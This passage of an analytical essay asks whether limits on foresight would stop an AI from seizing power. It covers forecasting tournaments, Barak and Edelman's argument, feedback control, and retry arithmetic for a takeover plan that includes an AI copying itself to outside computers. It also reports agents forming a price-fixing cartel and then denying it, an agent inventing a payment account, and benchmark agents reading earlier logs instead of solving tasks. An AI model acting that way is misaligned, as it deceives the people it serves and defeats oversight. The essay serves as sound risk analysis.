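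### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a testable version of the foresight objection. They think AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. At the rest, they argue, much of the error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

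Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction is imprecise. Human forecasters are often poorly calibrated, so events they call 70 percent likely might happen only 60 percent of the time. It is unclear whether an AI that won only by avoiding that fault would refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't give a number for "meaningfully". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, counts the forecasting claim among those that the evidence has refuted or soon will. But to refute it, AI would have to clearly beat the best human forecasters, not just tie with them.

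### AI in the forecasting tournaments

When researchers launched *ForecastBench* (2024), a test with 1,000 regularly updated questions about the future, expert forecasters beat the best language model. AI forecasters have since improved greatly. The strongest usually consist of one or more general language models and a program that has them split a question into smaller ones, search the news, make several separate estimates and combine them. When Alexander asked one such system, FutureSearch, whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, it consulted 212 sources and answered 7 percent after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system answered 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent.

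These systems can also practise in a way people can't. A developer can give a model only the information available before some past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again, because the model has no memory of the earlier attempt. This works well only if the model has no information about the outcome. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, many papers claiming that AI matches superforecasters on past questions disclose such leaks. Tournaments on future events avoid this problem.

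Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the Metaculus Cup every season, a contest of about fifty questions that both people and AI systems can enter. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on the site gave a 15 percent chance that an AI would win the summer cup. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Luck plays a large part in a contest with so few questions, and one of Preseen's entries was only 40th halfway through the summer.

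Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals answered 96 of the bots' 348 questions in spring 2025 and 99 of 297 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals in each round.

| Round | Bot team's points per question relative to professionals | Statistically significant? |
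|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, a team leads by 20 points if it gave what happened a probability of about 61 percent and the other gave it 50 percent. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.1 percent against 50. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. That implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better than the other.

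The gap between the teams has nearly vanished, but the best individuals are still human. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The narrow gap depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals.

ForecastBench results are now similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions that the institute generates automatically from economic and other data, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters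 in preliminary results. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that such questions favour AI because they come with plenty of historical data. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute makes much the same point. Another limitation is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the change in questions.

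Another problem with the market questions, described in *The copier line* (2026), is that forecasters can see the current market price and copy it. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none did demonstrably better. People and AI systems may therefore score equally on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but it has existed only since 2024, so nobody can yet score the longest ones. The results show that AI has caught up with excellent human forecasters over weeks and months, but not whether its accuracy falls more slowly than theirs over years.

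A planner also needs conditional forecasts, or predictions of what would happen if somebody took a particular action. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a better test.

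### A shared ceiling or a crossing point

AI and the best human forecasters now score about the same. Both may be near the limit of what anyone could predict, in which case AI will level off. Or AI may be passing the human level and still improving.

Daniel Reeves, who worked on a 2010 study of prediction markets, defends the idea that people and AI share a limit on forecasting in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026). The study covered American football, baseball and film revenues, and markets were only slightly more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. Reeves thinks most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather, so he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. He limits this prediction to the next couple of years and allows that an actual superintelligence might be different. He also rejects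 the broader lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw, because he expects AI to eventually be far better than people at most things, with forecasting an exception.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) that sport is a misleading example, because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. The sports markets in the 2010 study had a Brier score of about 0.21, which is about 0.04 better than always answering 50 percent. A perfect forecaster would get the same score on events with a 70 percent chance. Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, scored about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always answering 50 percent and is the best possible score for events with an 86 percent chance. So world events are more predictable than sport, at least on the questions Metaculus chooses, but these scores don't show how much forecasters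 could still improve.

Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast much better than the best people, and makes some very rough estimates of how much better. He considers events that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50 percent. The best possible AI would give them 54 percent on average if it improved on people by as much as markets improved on simple models. It would give them 62 percent if people were as far from perfect forecasting as the best human chess players seem to be from perfect chess. On such questions, a well-calibrated forecaster with those averages would have a Brier score of about 0.23 or 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. That improvement would be worth a great deal to an investor, but the AI would still be far from foreseeing everything.

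In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville gives another reason to expect AI forecasting to improve. AI forecasters still have obvious faults. They cannot open some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability. If they can match top humans despite these faults, they should do better once developers fix them. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has a stake in the answer, but the argument is sound. It supports at least a small lead for AI, as do the large differences in skill among human forecasters, but neither rules out a limit on accuracy not far above the best people.

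More tournaments will help, but to confirm a true lead of one point, Metaculus would need about forty times as many questions as in summer 2026, assuming they were as variable. A large lead would show up much sooner. Alexander expects the answer to start becoming clear by mid-2027 and to be decisive a year later. Metaculus projected in February 2026 that even ordinary language models with a standard prompt could pass its professionals by mid-2027. If AI stayed level with the professionals for several years while improving at other tasks, the case for a shared ceiling would be strong.

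Researchers could also use existing forecasts to check whether people and AI systems have both reached the limit of what public information allows. If they had, they would give the same event the same probability. If they instead give different probabilities, a and b, the midpoint has a better Brier score than the average of their two scores, by (a − b)²/4. A typical disagreement of 20 percentage points would mean an improvement of 0.01, about a twelfth of the professionals' score of 0.12, and would prove that there is at least that much room for improvement. Close agreement would be harder to interpret, since both sides may make the same mistakes.

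The most informative test of the foresight objection would compare accuracy at different lead times. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. It could ask people and AI systems the same questions 60 days, 300 days and three years before the outcome. Superforecasters once matched the accuracy of ordinary forecasters while predicting five times as far ahead. If AI systems gained a similar advantage over superforecasters, they would predict events about four years ahead as well as superforecasters now predict them at 300 days.

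## Does a plan to gain power need long foresight?

Predicting events four years ahead instead of one helps a planner only if the plan depends on events that far in the future. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that gaining power over humanity requires such a plan, so an AI would have no great advantage in pursuing it. Their critics reply that a planner who can watch events and correct mistakes needs much less foresight.

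### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass today's humans at programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades. For the sake of argument, they also accept that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that it would defeat people who have good AI tools of their own.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if somebody can judge the finished work on its own merits. Designing a bridge counts, because engineers can calculate whether it will stand before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can confidently assess before carrying it out. They count taking over the world as long-term, since it might involve setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories.

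They argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. If politics and business, like the weather, can't be predicted far ahead, then long-range planners have to rely on rules of thumb, which a person can apply about as well as a machine.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with the help of AI engineers and advisers, and the other run by an AI. An AI adviser can justify its recommendations in terms people understand, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. The AI chief executive would gain an edge only from strategies that nobody could explain so simply, like a chess program's decision to give up its queen after examining a vast number of replies. The board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in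 the real world, where unpredictable events disrupt long sequences of moves and counter-moves.

A hostile AI would also face people with far better tools than today's. Barak and Edelman suggest that developers could extract the useful parts of a long-term AI and use them in short-term systems. An AI could also explain its reasoning to people, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. People might use such tools to write software that is mathematically proven to be secure.

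But the distinction between the two kinds of goal is not very sharp. A commenter on the essay objected that science has long-term projects too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that the approach would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. An AI that could do research like Hamilton's would already have some of the ability that Barak and Edelman associate with leaders.

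Chess also shows that a partnership between people and machines may not last. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now add nothing. If business strategy leaves as much room to surpass human skill as chess does, the human chief executive will eventually be unnecessary too.

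### The test scores of doctors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from a study of Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army. The table gives the average score for several occupations, in standard deviations above the mean for all the men tested. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor scored higher than about 88 percent of the men, and the average head of a large firm higher than about 80 percent.

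| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

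The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

Jeffrey Heninger offers another explanation on AI Impacts. A chief executive may also need charisma or other traits, and a firm that insists on these has to accept less intelligence. If twelve unrelated traits matter equally, and a firm finds someone three standard deviations above the mean on the total, that person will on average be only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. This is almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though intelligence matters as much as any other trait in this example. An AI might not face the same trade-off, since its developers could try to improve all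 twelve traits at once.

The table contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. The average score rises from 0.4 to 0.85 as firms get bigger, and running a bigger firm presumably involves more people and longer plans. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that we can learn little from differences among people about a mind far outside the human range, and that reply also applies here.

Heninger accepts part of the theory, agreeing that chaos reduces the gain from each increase in intelligence, so the gap between an AI and a person may be smaller than many people expect. But finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system and knowing when to use them is also difficult, and Heninger thinks intelligence still gives some advantage in doing so.

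### Rewards that come only at the end

Barak and Edelman also doubt that reinforcement learning can produce good long-term planners. Suppose that a system receives a reward only after H steps, and that every step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The share of attempts that reach the reward is

(1 − p)ᴴ.

If each step has a 2 percent chance of ruining the attempt, about 67 percent of 20-step attempts succeed, but fewer than 2 percent of 200-step attempts do. With 1,000 steps, only about one attempt in 600 million succeeds. A system that almost never succeeds gets almost no information about which of its actions were good. AlphaZero could learn long games partly because a computer can return a game to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a company or a country.

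The formula is correct, but the result depends heavily on p. If the risk at each step falls from 2 percent to half a percent, 37 percent of 200-step attempts succeed instead of under 2 percent. Developers now begin reinforcement learning with a model that has learned a great deal from text, so it makes fewer fatal mistakes than a model trained from scratch. They can also reward progress along the way. If there is a reward after every 20 steps, the system reaches the first one in two thirds of its attempts, even with the original 2 percent risk.

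Intermediate rewards help only if someone can tell whether the first 20 steps went well. An automatic test can often check this for a computer program, but nobody can reliably judge the first year of a ten-year political strategy. The difficulty therefore depends less on the number of steps than on how long it takes to find out whether they worked. For this reason, Barak and Edelman expect developers to train most systems on short-term objectives. They add that such systems would pursue a distant goal like world domination only if it helped with those objectives, but this is a claim about an AI's goals rather than its abilities.

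### Steering instead of predicting

The main reply to the foresight objection is that controlling something takes less foresight than predicting it. A driver can follow a winding road by making repeated small corrections, without working out every turn of the wheel before setting off. Engineers call this feedback control.

Suppose an object's distance from its intended course doubles every second, and a controller can measure the object's position to within a millimetre. If the controller makes one correction and then leaves the object alone, a remaining error of one millimetre grows to more than a kilometre in 20 seconds. But if it measures and corrects every second, it can keep the object within two millimetres of its course for as long as it keeps working, without ever predicting more than a second ahead.

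If the controller made a correction only every ten seconds, the error would reach about a metre and take a much harder push to remove. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has criticized the argument from chaos at length, describes speed, accurate prediction and force as substitutes for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can manage with poor predictions and gentle pushes.

Branwen applies this to Heninger's example of pinball. Nobody can predict many bounces ahead, but expert players catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They have to predict only one shot at a time, and they keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. According to Branwen, they can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they get tired. Even if they usually last only hours, we can infer almost nothing about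 the highest possible score from the limit on prediction. Heninger knew that experts play this way, but took their avoidance of chaos as a sign that chaos restricts them. Branwen adds that somebody who cared only about the score could move the ball with a magnet, pay an expert to play or tamper with the display.

Some chaotic systems take even less attention to control than pinball. A double pendulum, which is a rod hanging from the end of another rod, swings chaotically if released from high up. Shaking its pivot fast enough can hold both rods upright, without any measurement or prediction. Fusion researchers use fast automatic controls to contain a chaotic hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Heninger says that people can partly control even the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust their efforts every day.

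Some critics object that the argument from chaos would equally rule out human success. People live with the same weather, markets and unpredictable rivals, yet they have founded lasting states and travelled to the Moon. To show that an AI could do no better, a skeptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which would be hard to reconcile with the progress most people still expect from human science. This objection works well against anyone who thinks chaos makes ambitious plans impossible, but less well against Barak and Edelman, who accept that both sides can succeed and claim only that the more intelligent side gains little extra.

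Feedback control also requires an AI to see the results of its actions soon enough and be able to act again. An AI seeking power might not meet these requirements. If it is hiding its intentions, it has fewer chances to do either, and if it loses contact with the outside world, it can no longer correct anything. Its opponents can use feedback too. A bank that notices strange payments can freeze an account without understanding the plan behind them. Much therefore depends on which side notices and reacts first, and computers can react much faster than groups of people who have to agree on a decision.

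### Knowing who will win

People sometimes doubt predictions of disaster on the grounds that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. An ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since that would require playing as well as Stockfish does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the smarter an AI pursuing a goal in the real world is, the easier it will be to predict that it will reach its goal, even though its actions will be harder to predict.

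Stockfish doesn't need perfect foresight to win, either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through Black's defences. A human can see that the game will be a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Yet its rating is about 3,700, compared with a human record of 2,882, and the standard formula predicts that a player with that lead will score about 99 percent of the available points. Some of its long-range evaluations are worse than a beginner's, but such positions are too rare to affect its results much.

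These examples show that a player can be unpredictable, have flawed foresight and still be almost certain to win, but not that intelligence leads to success as reliably in the real world as it does in chess. We can predict Stockfish's victory because we know how much skill matters in chess and have seen the program play many games. Nobody would make the same prediction if Stockfish were guessing coin tosses. Barak and Edelman think long-term strategy is more like guessing coin tosses, and anyone who relies on the chess example assumes they are wrong.

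A small advantage can be enough, however, if a contest has many rounds. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each round will win most of 101 rounds about 84 percent of the time, and most of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9 percent of the time. So an AI that made slightly better short-term decisions than its rivals might win in the long run without any long-range plan. It would have to survive the rounds it lost, as a company usually can but a conspirator may not.

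### Plans with second chances

A planner can make a long plan much more reliable without seeing further ahead if it notices when a step fails and can try again. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the planner can try each failed step a second time, a step fails only if both attempts do, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. The chance that the whole plan succeeds rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 percent.

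This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does the AI no harm and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Skeptics can question both assumptions. In the mail-order scenario, if one laboratory refuses the AI's order, the AI can try another. But if guards catch an AI copying itself to an outside computer, they may shut it down, and if an open attack fails, the survivors will know who their enemy is. A second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first, for instance because the AI has misunderstood how a security system works.

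| What happens after a failed step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No second attempts | 36 percent |
| One second attempt at every step | 95 percent |
| One second attempt at 15 steps, none at the other 5 | 75 percent |
| One second attempt at 10 steps, none at the other 10 | 58 percent |
| One second attempt at every step, but one failure in five alerts opponents and ends the plan | 79 percent |
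| One second attempt at every step, but it works only half the time | 60 percent |

Just five steps without a second chance raise the risk of failure from 5 percent to about 25 percent, and nearly all of that risk comes from those five steps. People who want to stop an AI from seizing power could therefore concentrate on making failed steps easy to notice and hard to retry.

The AI could choose a plan with few irreversible steps and leave those until its opponents could do little about them. Bostrom's scenario follows this order, with a long secret phase before the open one. But the AI would have no chance to rehearse the most dangerous part of the plan, so it would need either foresight or skill without practice for it.

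### AI agents in charge of a shop

Running a business is a useful test of this because the owner has to pursue one goal for months while prices, customers and suppliers change. Andon Labs, a start-up that studies what AI agents can do, has built simulated and real businesses for them to run.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with about $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had averaged $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

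Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at obtaining low prices. The record has risen by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, though it calculated this figure and did not have a person run the machine. If the estimate is right, the best AI earns about a quarter of that amount, and closing the gap at the present rate would take nearly five more years.

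Another version of the test puts several agents in competition. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing agreement and sent its competitors to expensive suppliers. Several simulated months later, it denied having done so. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The agents can evidently adapt to opponents and exploit them, at least when competing against other AI systems in a simulation.

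Real customers have been harder to deal with. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its offices. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic also reports that Claudius told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss.

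Newer models and better tools improved the results. In the second phase, which added machines in New York and London, Anthropic largely eliminated money-losing weeks. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. An AI "chief executive" supervising it helped less. The supervisor cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, according to HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. A similar pair of agents at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices spent their money on items including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

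In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and had two human employees, and that rent was $7,500 a month. After about five months, a little over $60,000 remained, and the shop had taken in only about $20,000, roughly what the AI cost to run, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The true loss is probably larger, because rent and AI fees alone would account for almost all the spending these figures imply, leaving hardly anything for wages and stock.

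Luna, an AI store manager, priced a book at $48 when it normally sells for $25. It also forgot an attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its AI manager, Mona, arranged electricity, internet access and a permit for outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at one time (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

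By November, the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. Mona had noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. Lunch customers then walked out, some saying they would never return, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Mona used feedback, but it reduced waste at the expense of profit.

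The latest test used stronger models but lasted only 77 hours. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and the agents had to decide what to sell without human help. All 15 lost money. Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost $203 on average, Gemini's made one sale and lost $256, and Astra's made none and lost $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than data, that doing nothing would be most profitable.

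Three days is too short to judge a new company, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Many shops and cafés with human managers also lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs has no human-run branch for comparison. Still, an ordinary manager would probably not have stopped selling food in a café. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy tasks one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI progress.

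So far, the results are consistent with Barak and Edelman's view that AI would not make an outstanding chief executive, but not with their explanation that the distant future is too chaotic to predict. These agents forgot what they had done, or failed to notice that a decision was going badly. Luna didn't need to predict the distant future to price a book correctly, and Mona could have learned what its customers wanted by asking the baristas. Developers could correct such faults with better memory and feedback, without improving the agents' long-range predictions.

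## Can reasoning replace data and experiments?

An agent can correct its mistakes only if it can observe them. In the mail-order scenario, the AI can't do this, because the proteins must assemble themselves correctly the first time anyone mixes them. It has to predict their behavior from existing knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little data than people do. The best-known example is a falling apple.

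### Three frames of a falling apple

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky uses humans to stand in for a superintelligence. Their average IQ is 140, and the stars in their sky begin to flicker in code. The code contains pictures of another universe with different physics, and a new picture arrives every ten years. Physicists can predict the fifth picture almost exactly. The aliens who send the pictures live so slowly that people have a long time to think between messages. People eventually take over the aliens' world by emailing its laboratories and tricking an alien into mixing some vials. The plan takes three days of the aliens' time and half a billion years of human time.

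Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, mass bends space and time. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have this theory as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

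A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined this claim in 2023, assuming that the AI has no other information but can decode the images. Two frames of a slowly turning apple already contain a lot. Markings near the middle of the red patch move further than those near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. An AI could infer that it is seeing a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame reveals acceleration. If the apple's height is x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames a time Δt apart, then

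acceleration = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt².

At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 cm further in the second interval than in the first, a difference a webcam can easily record.

The AI could not tell from the frames why the apple accelerates. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side in a video do not visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Over three frames, this moves each apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, and titotal notes that a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies out of view, when simpler explanations fit the frames just as well.

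| Explanation of the fall | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|
| Everything accelerates downwards at a fixed rate | Gravity at very different heights, or the Moon's orbit |
| The camera is in an accelerating spaceship | The direction of "down" in distant places |
| The ground attracts an unseen property, like electric charge | The fall of many different materials |
| Masses attract each other, as Newton thought | The planets' orbits, or the pull between heavy balls in a laboratory |
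| Mass bends space and time, as Einstein thought | Mercury's orbit, or starlight passing close to the Sun |

None of these observations is in the video. To measure the gravitational pull between balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. The evidence that separates Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century more than Newton's theory implies. For the falling apple, the two theories' predictions differ by less than the width of an atom.

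The images titotal showed readers were also computer-generated, and the software included neither theory of gravity. An AI that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

### Why a large image is not enough

Some defenders of Yudkowsky's claim appeal to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of learning that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so the method initially favors shorter explanations. The laws of general relativity might fit into a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, so there seems to be more than enough data to pick out the theory.

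The mathematics shows what is wrong with this. If theories A and B take K_A and K_B bits to write down, the odds between them after seeing the data are

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = 2^(K_B − K_A) × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than a rule that everything accelerates downwards at a fixed rate. The odds against it begin at about 10³⁰ to 1. A hundred bits of evidence could make up the difference, but only if the two theories make different predictions about those bits. If both fit the frames equally well, the odds don't change, however many megabytes the images contain. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a cheap one if the lens cap is on. Yudkowsky likewise grants in *That Alien Message* that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is completely uncorrelated.

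A defender can still question how the theories' lengths compare, because a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. Apples also need chemistry, so a picture of one is some evidence for laws under which apples can grow. But a program that derived the picture from fundamental laws would also have to describe a planet, a camera and this particular apple, which would take far more bits than the laws. A crude description of a red object moving in front of a background might well be shorter than that program.

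As worded, Yudkowsky's claim is only that general relativity would be under consideration, and an ideal reasoner that goes through every short theory would certainly include it. Such a reasoner might even find it early, since acceleration inside a closed spaceship is hard to distinguish from gravity, and Einstein started from much the same observation. But there are up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs of one kilobyte, so being on the list is little reason to believe a theory. An engineer who wants to use one needs a reason to believe it over its rivals, and three frames don't provide that. Solomonoff induction also requires infinite computing power, so no real machine could carry it out.

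The apple is therefore a poor example, but Yudkowsky's broader point still holds. Humans are probably far from learning all they could from the data they already have, and titotal agrees that an AI could deduce the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did.

### The 1911 test

A real AI would start with a library rather than three frames. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested a test closer to this situation in February 2026. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis connects the test with artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas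 em dois a três anos* (2026) describes another version, in which an AI with the knowledge of 1901 must make Einstein's 1905 discoveries.

The 1911 version is a good test of reasoning because much of the necessary evidence already existed, but no one had yet found the idea that connected it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades, and Einstein had published the special theory of relativity in 1905.

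Several groups have trained models on old text. The independent researcher Michael Hla built one, called Machina Mirabilis, from texts written before 1900. Hla described to it experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which was a step towards general relativity. When asked about light knocking electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. But it reportedly usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

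A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers and learned from English texts published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions Hassabis's question but does not report a test on relativity. It does report a test of whether the model could write programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after the model's texts end. Given some examples, talkie wrote a few correct one-line programs. In one case, shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had some grasp of how to reverse a procedure, but it did much worse than a similar model trained on the modern web.

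Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is hard. Some scanned books have wrong dates, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes. Despite a filter, information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into talkie. A single modern footnote about Einstein could spoil the 1911 test. The questions can also give away too much, since a physicist who describes the lift to a model has already picked out the clue that matters.

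These failures are weak evidence about the strongest AI systems. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares five families of models trained on old text, of which talkie is the largest. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough historical text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. So anyone who runs Hassabis's test has to use a weak model or find a way to train a strong one on less text.

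The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency avoids the problem of old text with its Albert Benchmark (ARIA, 2026), in which an AI agent has to discover the hidden rules of a simulated world that it could not have read about during training. Even then, when earlier agents' logs were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of working out the rules.

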